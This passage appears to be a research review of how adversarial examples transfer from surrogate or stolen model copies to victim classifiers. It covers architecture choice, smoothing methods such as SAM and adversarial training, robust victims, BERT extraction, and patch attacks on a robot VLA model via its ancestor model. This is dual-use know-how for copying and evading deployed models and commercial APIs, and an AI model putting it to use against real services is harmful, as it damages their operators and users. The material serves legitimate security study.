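The choice of queries mattered even more than the architecture. When the attacker queried the victim with images from TinyImageNet, which covers 200 classes, a DenseNet-161 copy gave the owner's label for 99.7% of the watermark images. The test may have favoured TinyImageNet, since the AlexNet copy used to choose the watermark images was also trained on it. But CIFAR-100 images also raised the matched copy's rate above 99%, so the way the watermark images were chosen probably doesn't fully explain the high rates.

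Yang and colleagues designed their watermark so that anyone copying the model would find it hard to avoid copying the watermark too. A victim's adversarial weaknesses aren't designed that way, so the watermark is an imperfect stand-in for them. Still, the result raises the possibility that varied queries could also make up for much of an architecture mismatch in transfer attacks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

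Nearly all the architectures in these extraction experiments are convolutional. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which use self-attention to combine information from all the patches of an image. Most studies of transfer between the two families use separately trained models instead of stolen copies, so they show how much the architectures differ before the surrogate learns from the victim.

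Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% to limit the effect of differences in ability. For each pair, they crafted adversarial examples on each model using 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, tested them on the other model, and averaged the two transfer rates. They counted only images that both models had classified correctly before the attack.

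Their similarity score is the natural logarithm of this average, in percent, so a score of 4.23 corresponds to a transfer rate of about 69%. They also trained many versions of a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) to see how much transfer drops when the architecture stays the same. The table converts their average scores back to percentages, which gives typical rates, not exact means.

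| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 57% | 68% |
| Training method | 26% | 31% |

The corresponding figure for pairs among the 69 architectures is 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture affects similarity more than training does. But changing the training method while keeping the ResNet-50 architecture also lowers transfer substantially, from 69% to 26%. The 69 models also differ somewhat in training, so architecture alone can't account for the whole drop to 15%.

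This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' conclusion that the training method matters much more than the architecture. But they switched between training with and without labels, whereas Hwang and colleagues also included smaller changes, such as different ways of altering the training images. A copy with the right architecture can evidently still be a poor surrogate if its training differs enough from the victim's.

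To find out which parts of the architecture matter, Hwang and colleagues also described each model by 13 components and trained a regression model to predict the similarity scores from the differences in those components. The basic type of network mattered most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as standard components such as the activation function. Switching to a kind of convolution that needs less computation made little difference.

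The boundary between convolutional networks and transformers is not strict. Sorting the models into ten groups by transfer put ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, in the same group as Swin-T, a transformer. Both begin by cutting the image into 4-by-4 blocks of pixels. An attacker who can't match the victim's architecture exactly might still benefit from matching the way the victim first processes an image.

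The gap between the families may arise partly because they respond to different kinds of detail. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that self-attention tends to smooth out fine patterns, whereas convolution tends to emphasise them. A perturbation that relies on pixel-scale texture could therefore work well on a convolutional surrogate but have little effect on a transformer.

They also ran an experiment that resembles extraction, training 25 small vision transformers, each on the labels chosen by a different teacher model. When the teacher was also a transformer, students tended to be more accurate if the teacher was more similar to them (a correlation of 0.70). With other teachers, the relationship was reversed (−0.51), and the most accurate student had a convolutional teacher. The first correlation could be chance (p = 0.078), but the results again suggest that the best pairing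 for accuracy need not be the best for transfer.

### How wide is the gap now?

*NAT* (2025) describes an attack that trains a generator to disrupt individual neurons in a VGG-16 surrogate. With one query per image, its average success rate was 84.0% on 16 convolutional models, 53.6% on convolution-transformer hybrids, and 25.0% on seven transformers. With 40 queries per image, the rate on transformers rose to 53.5%, still well below the single-query rate on convolutional models.

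Attacks can transfer better from a transformer surrogate to a convolutional victim than the other way around. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), several recent attacks with a ViT-B/16 surrogate fooled four convolutional networks between 67% and 86% of the time. All the attacks tested did much worse when the surrogate was Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and the victim was ViT-B/16. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture family might therefore do better with a transformer surrogate, though only one pair of models was tested in both directions.

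A newer way of crafting examples narrows the gap considerably. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's compressed representation inside a generative model instead of its pixels. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, its examples fooled four transformer-based victims 86.5% of the time on average, 13.7 points more than earlier attacks. With a VGG-16 surrogate, the average across all its victims was 98.4%, which the paper suggests is due to VGG's simple, generic features. *NAT* also used a VGG-16 surrogate but reached only 25.0% on transformers. The two studies tested different victims and altered images differently, so the attack alone can't account for the difference in results. Still, the results show that the transfer rate between families depends on more than the two architectures.

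Transfer within a family also varies from one family to another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 91% to 93% between different transformers and 72% to 82% between different convolutional networks on medical images. However, the study used models trained on ImageNet and didn't retrain them to recognise medical conditions. They would get many of the images wrong without any attack, so these rates are hard to interpret.

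### The same design or the same weights?

Two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights, but developers often start from the same public pretrained model and fine-tune it, adjusting its weights for their own task. A surrogate built from the same pretrained model as the victim has the same architecture and similar weights, so high transfer from it doesn't show that the architecture is responsible.

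Hwang and colleagues separate the effect of shared architecture from that of inherited weights fairly well. Their ResNet-50 models shared an architecture and a training method but started from different random weights, and the typical transfer rate between them was still 69%. Juuti and colleagues also trained all their networks from scratch, so shared pretrained weights can't explain the advantage of their matched pairs.

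Pretraining can matter more than matching the victim's architecture when the goal is an accurate copy. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested Knockoff Nets, an extraction attack that queries the victim with a large collection of public images. The attack worked well when victim and copy both started from pretrained models, even with different architectures, but less well when the victim was a small network trained from scratch. Networks pretrained on the same public images have probably learned similar visual features, which would give the copy a head start. The study measured how well the copies performed, so it doesn't show whether this head start also improves adversarial transfer.

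Research on robot controllers tests the effect of shared weights more directly. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Its developers built it from Prismatic-7B, a public model that answers questions about images. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) optimised adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns placed in the camera's view, on three public models and tested them on OpenVLA. A lower task success rate means a stronger attack.

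| Surrogate | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's task success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33% to 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Language model only | 44% to 45% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Neither language model nor image encoder | Close to the rate with a random patch |

The attacker didn't query OpenVLA to build any of these surrogates. Knowing the victim's ancestor was enough to produce the strongest attack. Sharing only the language model helped much less, plausibly because a patch has to pass through the image encoder first. But Prismatic-7B has both the same image encoder design as OpenVLA and related weights. To separate the effects of design and weights, researchers would need to test a surrogate with the same design but independently trained weights.

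*JECA^2* (2026) crafted adversarial examples on SIDA, a detector of manipulated images, and fooled another detector, FakeShield, 38.5% of the time. The paper suggests this may be because both use transformer-based image encoders. Against closed commercial models, whose encoders are unknown, the attack succeeded only 12% to 18% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise.

Pretraining that isn't specific to the victim seems to help transfer little. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested surrogates with and without ImageNet pretraining against image services run by Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Pretraining lowered the average misclassification rate by about 2 percentage points for object recognition and raised it by 1 to 2 points for gender classification.

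### What is the architecture worth to an attacker?

The digit experiment gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to know the victim's architecture. Transfer averages 59% across the five victims when the attacker always matches the architecture. An attacker who must pick one surrogate without knowing which victim they face does best with the three-layer network, which averages 40%. For the ResNet victim in *Army of Thieves*, using the right architecture raised transfer by at least 26 points.

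Published extraction results often include some of the benefit of matching architectures. Oliynyk and colleagues list several studies in which the victim and copy are both ResNet-34 or both LeNet, an early convolutional network. Transfer rates from such experiments could be higher than an attacker who has to guess the architecture would achieve.

Keeping the architecture secret may not stop an attacker for long. Jagielski and colleagues note that a model's answers can reveal information about its architecture and training settings. An attacker might not need to infer the architecture, because one set of answers can train several copies. *Army of Thieves* trained all five of its copies on the victim's labels for the same 27,000 images. With transfer rates ranging from 72% to 98%, testing 100 examples from each copy would almost certainly show which one was best. The attacker would then need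 some extra computing time and a few hundred extra queries to get around the secrecy.

This works only if a suitable architecture is among the candidates, and commercial services may use designs unlike any public model. Mao and colleagues tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method on the four services, with 36,000 adversarial images for each task. They trained their surrogates on labelled public photographs rather than on the services' answers. None of the three architectures they compared (Inception, VGG and ResNet) was consistently best.

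The size of the surrogate mattered little too. In object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on average. In gender classification, the 50-layer network did about 2 points worse than the 18-layer one. Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of medium depth can beat both shallower and deeper ones, so the effect of size isn't monotonic. The choice of service mattered much more. In object recognition, the average misclassification rate ranged from 6% for Alibaba to 23% for Google.

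These results are consistent with a benefit from matching, because the services' architectures are unknown and possibly none of the surrogates matched. However, a matched surrogate doesn't always produce the strongest attacks. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that testing with a surrogate that has the victim's own architecture and training procedure can badly understate the victim's vulnerability, because surrogates whose training stops early can produce stronger attacks.

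## Can a smoother or less faithful copy attack better?

Stopping a surrogate's training early makes it a worse classifier, but its adversarial examples may transfer better. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, the attacker saves the surrogate after every pass through the CIFAR-10 training images and crafts adversarial examples on the saved versions. When the surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18, the strongest attacks came from versions trained for about 20 to 40 passes, compared with 80 to 89 for full training. The table shows the accuracy of separately trained victims when attacked from a ResNet-18 surrogate with ε = 0.05, or about 13/255.

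| Victim | I-FGSM, full training | I-FGSM, stopped early | MI-FGSM, full training | MI-FGSM, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.6% | 2.1% | 15.9% | 2.2% |

Momentum, which MI-FGSM adds to I-FGSM, helps on the fully trained surrogate because it carries the attack past small peaks in the loss that are absent from the victim's. It makes no difference on the undertrained surrogate, presumably because there are few such peaks. The paper attributes the gain from stopping the surrogate's training early to lower curvature and to gradients that look more like those of other models.

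Early stopping helps some surrogates more than others. On ImageNet, attacks from a fully trained DenseNet-121 surrogate cut a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to 17.1%, while attacks from one stopped early cut it to 5.3%. With MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, early stopping changed little, and attacks on three of the five victims became slightly weaker. The researchers chose the best stopping point for these figures after seeing the results. A real attacker could probably find it by practising on their own models, since the same point was best for every victim in all but one type of attack.

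### Penalising complexity

Regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, is another way to get a simpler surrogate. Demontis and colleagues trained a weakly and a strongly regularised surrogate for each of five kinds of classifier: a linear and a nonlinear support vector machine, logistic regression, ridge regression and a small neural network. They chose settings that gave similar test accuracy, so the comparison mostly shows the effect of complexity.

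They ran the experiment on the handwritten 8s and 9s described earlier and on DREBIN, a collection of about 125,000 Android apps, about 5,000 of them malicious. The app classifiers used 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but couldn't remove any, since removing one might break the app.

The team repeated each experiment ten times with different data and counted how often the strongly regularised surrogate produced the better transfer attacks. If regularisation made no difference, the chance of the same surrogate doing better all ten times would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, and the chance of a split of at least nine to one would be about 0.02. On digits, the p-value was below 0.01 for all five kinds of classifier, so the strongly regularised surrogate must have done better every time.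 On apps, the p-value was below 0.01 for three kinds and 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks, which corresponds to doing better nine times out of ten.

These tests show that the advantage is consistent, but not how large it is. With only two levels of regularisation per classifier, they also can't show at what point more regularisation starts to hurt.

An attacker who chose the surrogate that was easiest to fool might well choose the wrong one. The simpler models were harder to fool directly, as described earlier. Weakly regularised support vector machines were fooled by tiny changes to a digit, but those changes often exploited bumps in the loss that other models didn't have.

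### A little robustness helps

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, also makes it smoother. Instead of the ordinary loss L(x), the model minimises the worst loss within a training budget r:

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + [max L(x + δ) − L(x)], over all δ no longer than r.

If the loss has a local minimum at x, its gradient there is zero, so the term in brackets is roughly σr²/2, where σ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Training therefore pushes σ down, and doubling r quadruples the penalty.

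Zhang and colleagues found that increasing r in adversarial training improves transfer at first and then reduces it. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As r increased from zero, curvature dropped steeply while the surrogate's gradients drifted slowly away from the victim's. At larger r, the surrogate was already about as smooth as it could get, but its gradients kept drifting.

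They argue that the drift happens because many adversarial examples don't resemble natural images. A surrogate trained on them learns from a different distribution than the victim did, and the difference grows with the budget.

Attacks on commercial image services using examples from the ImageNette surrogates showed the same rise and fall. The table shows untargeted success at ε = 8/255. The mild and strong surrogates had L2 training budgets of 1 and 5.

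| Surrogate's training | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| Mild adversarial training | 9.6% | 38.2% | 35.0% |
| Strong adversarial training | 7.8% | 22.2% | 15.6% |

The differences on Amazon are too small to be informative. On Alibaba, mild adversarial training nearly doubled the success rate, while strong training lowered it. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255, the surrogate with mild training was still the best on all three services, but the one with strong training did about as well as the standard surrogate or better. These results conflict with those of Mao and colleagues, who tested similar services and found no strong link between transfer and either adversarial training or data augmentation.

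### Better classifiers, worse surrogates

Data augmentation alters the training data so that a model generalises better. Zhang and colleagues tested four common kinds. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, and Cutout blanks out part of an image. Label smoothing (usually grouped with regularisation methods) changes only the label, giving every wrong class a small, equal share of the probability.

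They also tested methods that smooth the model without changing the data. Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the input gradient, so the model minimises

L(x, y) + λ‖∇L(x, y)‖,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Jacobian regularisation does the same with the gradients of the logits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) works on the weights instead. It looks for weights w whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them:

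minimise over w: max L(w + u), over all u no longer than ρ.

In practice, each training step moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

The table shows how often PGD examples from each surrogate fooled a VGG-16 victim at ε = 8/255. The augmentations are at the strongest setting tested.

| How the surrogate trains | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted |
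|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.4% | 32.7% | 28.7% |
| CutMix | 15.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Mixup | 27.6% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| Label smoothing | 46.8% | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| Cutout | 53.1% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 93.2% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 91.3% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 65.7% | 58.7% |
| SAM and input-gradient regularisation | 95.5% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
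| SAM and Jacobian regularisation | 96.6% | 77.6% | 76.6% |

Every augmentation in the table weakened the surrogate's attacks. The strong augmentations that left the smallest gap between training and test performance gave the weakest attacks, so good generalisation does not reliably predict transfer. The combinations of SAM with a penalty on input gradients gave the strongest attacks, without any improvement to the crafting method. Adding momentum to attacks from the standard surrogate raised untargeted success on this CIFAR-10 victim only to 75.6%.

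The methods seem to work in different ways. The standard surrogate's gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.14 with those of a VGG-16 victim on CIFAR-10. Mixup and CutMix each lowered this to about 0.04, while SAM raised it to 0.20 and SAM with Jacobian regularisation raised it to 0.22. Input-gradient regularisation left it at 0.14 yet raised untargeted transfer by 22 points, so nearly all of its benefit must come from something other than better alignment at the starting image. Smoothness is the obvious candidate, because a gradient that is useful at the first step stays useful for longer on a smooth surrogate.

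Smoothness alone doesn't determine which surrogate attacks best. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat input-gradient regularisation in 23 of 24 comparisons even though its surrogates were less smooth, but on ImageNette it lost 21 of 24. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against the advice that more regularisation is better.

Gradient alignment alone isn't enough for attacks to transfer well either. When the victim had also trained with Mixup, a Mixup surrogate's gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the victim's, four times that of a standard surrogate. But the Mixup surrogate's untargeted attacks succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the standard surrogate's.

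Smoothness matters more, and gradient similarity less, as the attack moves the image further. Averaged over four CIFAR-10 victims, the correlation between smoothness and attack success rises from 0.51 at ε = 4/255 to 0.74 at 16/255, while the correlation for gradient similarity falls from 0.89 to 0.70. The success of a small perturbation depends mostly on the attack's first direction, but a larger perturbation also needs that direction to remain effective further from the original image. Input-gradient regularisation, for example, lowered transfer to a DenseNet-121 victim from 70.7% to 63.7% at 4/255 but raised it from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255.

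Together, smoothness and similarity account for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the victim and ε. The surrogates come from a handful of training methods, and the team chose several of these because they expected them to affect smoothness. The percentages could be lower for a more varied set of surrogates.

These findings may also explain part of the gap between convolutional networks and transformers, since vision transformers are usually trained with strong augmentation, including Mixup. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ViT-B/16 with one trained from scratch using SAM. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but attacks crafted on it at ε = 16/255 fooled six convolutional victims 61% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the standard version. The two models also differ in pretraining and augmentation, so SAM may not account for all of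 the improvement in transfer.

### A test on stolen copies

All the surrogates so far learned from true labels, not from a victim's answers. In the most comparable test on stolen copies, Juuti and colleagues trained copies of their digit classifier in three ways with the same query method.

The first copy used the fixed learning rate of Papernot and colleagues and only ten passes through the data per round. The second used the victim's own learning rate and number of passes. The third used dropout, and the team chose its learning rate and number of passes by trying 30 combinations on the 100 seed images and keeping the one with the best accuracy on images held out of training.

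By the end, all three copies agreed with the victim equally often on the test set, but only the third showed the late rise in transfer that the team traced to dropout.

Surprisingly, imitating the victim's training settings gave a worse surrogate than tuning the settings on 100 digits, even though the tuning optimized for accuracy rather than transfer. An attack with tuning took about 26 minutes of computing time, compared with 4.5 minutes for the first method.

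Dropout is a form of regularisation, so the result is consistent with the work on surrogates trained without queries. But the team didn't measure smoothness or gradient alignment, and dropout may have helped only by limiting the overfitting mentioned earlier.

### Victims trained to resist attacks

So far the victims have mostly been ordinary classifiers. A company worried about evasion might adversarially train its model, which changes what an attacker can steal and what kind of copy they need.

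Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, found that adversarially trained victims can be easier to copy. Their attacker queried ResNet-34 victims with ImageNet pictures and trained VGG-16 copies on the returned probabilities. On photographs of house numbers, 15,000 queries gave 57.5% agreement with an ordinary victim and 65.8% with one trained on PGD examples. With 50,000 queries the gap shrank to 1.4 points, and one adversarially trained victim was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. Small differences are weak evidence here, because some of the PGD results match the FGSM results to the last digit, which suggests a transcription error in the table.

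They also report that the copies inherit robustness, because copies of adversarially trained victims classified adversarial examples more accurately than copies of ordinary victims did. According to the paper's discussion, those examples were aimed at the victim, so the test measures how well attacks transfer from victim to copy, while an attacker needs transfer from copy to victim. The test also doesn't show how the copy would hold up against a direct attack.

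The results are very different under a direct attack. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues copied an adversarially trained ResNet-18 using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and hard labels. In the plain version, the attacker queries the victim with ordinary photographs. In their method, BEST, the attacker first alters each photograph until the current copy gives all ten classes nearly equal probability. These "uncertain examples" lie where several of the copy's decision boundaries meet. The attacker then trains the copy on the victim's labels for these examples and repeats the process.

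| Extraction method | Agreement with the victim | Accuracy under direct attack (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Steps along the copy's gradient (Papernot and colleagues) | 71.4% | 12.1% |
| BEST | 82.3% | 29.1% |

The first and last copies agree with the victim almost equally often, but under attack the accuracy of one collapses while the other keeps a good part of its accuracy. A copy trained on ordinary queries can learn to label photographs as a robust victim does without becoming robust itself.

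Evidence from models trained without queries suggests that the robust copy would produce better attacks on the victim. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (November 2025) tested nine attacks on 12 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers and 66 defended ones. The table gives the average rise in the victims' error rate, in percentage points, at ε = 8/255. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

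| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| Defended | 20.9 | 9.0 |

Attacks work best when the surrogate and victim are both defended or both undefended. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, switching from an undefended surrogate to a defended one raised the damage to defended victims from 3.4 points to 17.2. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect against a VGG-16 they had adversarially trained with a fairly large budget. Untargeted attacks fooled it 22.5% of the time when they came from a standard surrogate and 69.6% of the time when they came from a surrogate with the same kind of training.

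Whether a surrogate is defended affects transfer, but the degree of robustness among defended surrogates seems not to matter. Replacing the median surrogate with the least or most robust one changed the average damage to defended victims by less than two points. In the ten-model comparison described earlier, the correlation between robustness and transfer was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

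This is consistent with the finding that mild robustness helps. Public defences for CIFAR-10 are designed to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which is strong adversarial training. Surrogates like these are probably well past the point where extra robustness stops helping attacks on ordinary victims.

### When should a copy be smooth?

Making an inexact copy less like the victim can help its adversarial examples transfer, even though every example from an exact copy transfers. This happens because some of the fine detail in a trained copy differs from the victim's.

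Suppose the victim's gradient at some image has a broad part of length 4 and a fine part of length 3, at right angles to each other, so its length is 5. An exact copy has the same gradient and therefore a cosine of 1 with the victim's. A trained copy has the same broad part, but its fine part has length 12 and is at right angles to both parts of the victim's gradient. The trained copy's gradient has length √(4² + 12²), or about 12.6, and its cosine with the victim's is 16 / (5 × 12.6), or about 0.25. If smoothing removes the fine part from both copies, only the broad part remains in each, and both cosines become 4/5 = 0.8.

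| Copy | Cosine before smoothing | Cosine after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trained | 0.25 | 0.8 |

Smoothing therefore helps the trained copy a great deal and harms the exact one. The example covers only the first step of an attack, and real smoothing also changes the broad part, which is why too much adversarial training does harm. Still, the example suggests that smoothing should remove the detail the copy got wrong and keep what it got right.

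A robust victim fits this view because its gradients change slowly. A smoother copy is therefore more faithful to it, even if measuring test agreement can't reveal this.

Under this rule, smoothing should help less as the attacker's queries make the copy's fine detail more accurate. None of these studies tested this. Surrogates trained on true labels learn nothing specific to the victim, so most of their fine detail is presumably their own, and they should gain the most from smoothing. The gains could be smaller for a copy trained on 100,000 of the victim's answers.

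Augmentation might also do less harm to a stolen copy. Mixup labels an even blend of a cat image and a dog image as half cat and half dog, but the victim may label it differently. An attacker can use one query to get the victim's actual output for the blended image and train the surrogate on that instead.

Adversarial training could be harder to use on a stolen copy because it needs a lot of data. Li and colleagues labelled 5,000 images with the victim's answers and trained the copy adversarially on them. The copy lost accuracy on ordinary images, and its robustness declined as training went on because it overfitted. But they were trying to match a robust victim, and an attacker who only wants a slightly smoother surrogate could use a much smaller training budget.

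SAM and the penalties on input gradients need no extra queries, so they would be easy to try first. A good test would be to extract copies of one victim at several query budgets, train each with and without smoothing, and measure transfer at the same ε. If the rule is right, the smoothed copies' advantage should shrink as the budget grows, and a close enough copy should attack better without smoothing.

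## Do the same patterns hold for text models?

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but can't change text this way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is halfway between "good" and "bad", so the attacker has to swap, add or delete whole words or characters. Text also has no natural equivalent of ε. Researchers can count the edits, but a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the model's new answer may then be correct.

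Gradients are still useful, because a language model first turns each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. If the attacker replaces a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′, the loss changes by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. This is the same linear estimate as for images, except that e′ has to come from a fixed vocabulary.

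Because replacements must come from a fixed vocabulary, a small error in the copy's gradient can either have no effect on the attack or weaken it. Suppose the victim's gradient is (4, 3) and the copy's is (3, 4), so their cosine is 0.96. If the available replacements shift the embedding by (2, 1) or (0, 1), the first scores higher under both gradients, and the attacker does as well as someone with white-box access. If the available shifts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second scores higher under the copy's gradient, but choosing it raises the victim's loss by 3 instead of 4.

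The jumps between tokens are also large, so the linear estimate is rough. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, therefore used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then measured the copy's actual loss for each one. They found that a shortlist of at least ten was critical for strong results.

Text victims are also often fine-tuned from a public pretrained language model, and an attacker can start a copy from the same one.

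### Copying BERT classifiers

The closest text counterpart to the experiments of Juuti and colleagues comes from *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). Its four victim models were fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Two rated the sentiment of reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp. The other two sorted AG news stories into four topics and blog posts into ten.

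The attacker fine-tuned the public version of BERT on the victim's probabilities. Because the victim's training texts were private, the attacker queried the news victim with CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other three with Amazon reviews. The basic query budget equaled the size of the victim's training set, which ranged from 7,098 texts for blogs to 520,000 for Yelp. He et al. estimated that the queries would cost $7 to $520 at Google's prices.

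An accurate copy often needed far fewer queries than the basic budget. With a tenth of that budget, the copies of the review and news classifiers came within 6 percentage points of their victims' accuracy. The blog copy reached only 36.8% accuracy, but its queries were only about 710 Amazon reviews, which don't much resemble blog posts.

In their attack, He and colleagues used the copy's gradients only to find the words that most affected its answer, then replaced those words with common misspellings. The table compares the basic budget with one five times as large.

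| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy, basic budget | Copy's accuracy, five times | Transfer, basic budget | Transfer, five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 85.5% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 94.1% | 95.0% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| AG news | 94.5% | 90.5% | 92.3% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Blogs | 97.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% | 64.9% | 76.5% |

More queries raised transfer on three of the four tasks. The exception is Trustpilot, where the copy's accuracy was already within 0.2 points of the victim's. The blog copy had the most room to improve, and its attacks gained the most transfer. He et al. attribute the gains to higher fidelity, but they measured the copies' accuracy rather than their agreement with the victim.

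They also tried three existing attacks that use only the copy's outputs, not its gradients. With the basic budget, these transferred 16% to 28% of the time on the review and news tasks and 35% to 53% on blogs. The gradient-guided attack was stronger on every task. Some of its advantage may come from using typos, because the other attacks edit text differently. Misspelling random words would have been a useful baseline, like random noise in the image experiments.

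A no-query baseline is missing too. Amazon reviews come with star ratings, so an attacker could fine-tune BERT on those ratings without querying the victim. That model would share the victim's starting weights and much of its task, and attacks built on it might transfer nearly as well as attacks built on a stolen copy.

### Labels, softer probabilities and noise

He and colleagues then changed what the victim returns. One change uses a temperature, τ, which turns each probability p into a new one proportional to

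p^(1/τ).

A temperature τ below 1 sharpens the probabilities, and one above 1 softens them. If a two-class victim gives its top label a probability of 99%, τ = 0.5 raises this to 99.99% and τ = 5 lowers it to about 71%. At τ = 0 only the top label is left. The other change adds random noise of strength σ. The transfer rates below are for the basic query budget.

| What the victim returns | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG news | Blogs |
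|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| Labels only | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |
| Sharpened, τ = 0.5 | 50.9% | 20.6% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| Softened, τ = 5 | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Light noise, σ = 0.05 | 55.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 64.0% |
| Moderate noise, σ = 0.2 | 49.7% | 25.4% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| Heavy noise, σ = 0.5 | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

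When the stolen model returned only labels instead of probabilities, attack transfer fell by 8 to 15 points on all four tasks, while the copies lost at most 2.6 points of accuracy. The same pattern appeared in digit classifiers, where probabilities improved attacks much more than they improved the copy's agreement with the stolen model.

Softening raised transfer on every task, although it gives the attacker no new information, since anyone who receives the ordinary probabilities can apply the same formula to them. It probably helps because fine-tuned BERT models are very confident, so the differences between the small probabilities barely affect the copy's training until softening magnifies them. If so, an attacker who softens the probabilities before training could beat the rates in the first row. By the same logic, a service gains little from sharpening its probabilities unless it also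 rounds them so that the attacker can't reverse the formula.

Moderate noise lowered transfer by 10 to 13 points on three tasks while reducing the victims' accuracy by at most 1.7 points. But it never reduced transfer more than returning only labels did. Only heavy noise lowered transfer well below the label-only rates, and it also lowered the victims' accuracy by 8 to 35 points.

Heavy noise reduced the copies' accuracy much less than the victims'. The blog victim's accuracy fell to 62.2%, but a copy trained on its noisy answers scored 81.8%, and the attacker didn't have to repeat any queries. Noise that differs from text to text tends to cancel out during training, much as it does in a majority vote.

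These rates are probably uncertain by several points. For example, light noise seems to have raised transfer on Trustpilot from 48.6% to 55.0% for no obvious reason. The gains from extra queries on Yelp and AG news are about that size. They are a little more convincing because the three other attacks also improved on those tasks, but all four attacks used the same copies.

### Same design or same starting weights?

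He and colleagues varied the models on AG News. BERT has a base version and a large version, which has about three times as many parameters. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT, but its developers trained it separately on more text. XLNet is another pretrained transformer with a different training method.

| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
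| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies' accuracy varies by less than 2 points, while their attacks' transfer rate ranges from 28% to 59%. Against BERT-base, the larger copy is slightly more accurate than the matched one, but its attacks' transfer rate is 10 points lower. Attacks from bigger copies of digit classifiers also transferred less often than those from matched copies.

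The first four rows are the stronger evidence because they compare two copies of the same victim. The last four rows use the same copy against different victims, and RoBERTa-large may handle typos better whichever copy the attacker uses.

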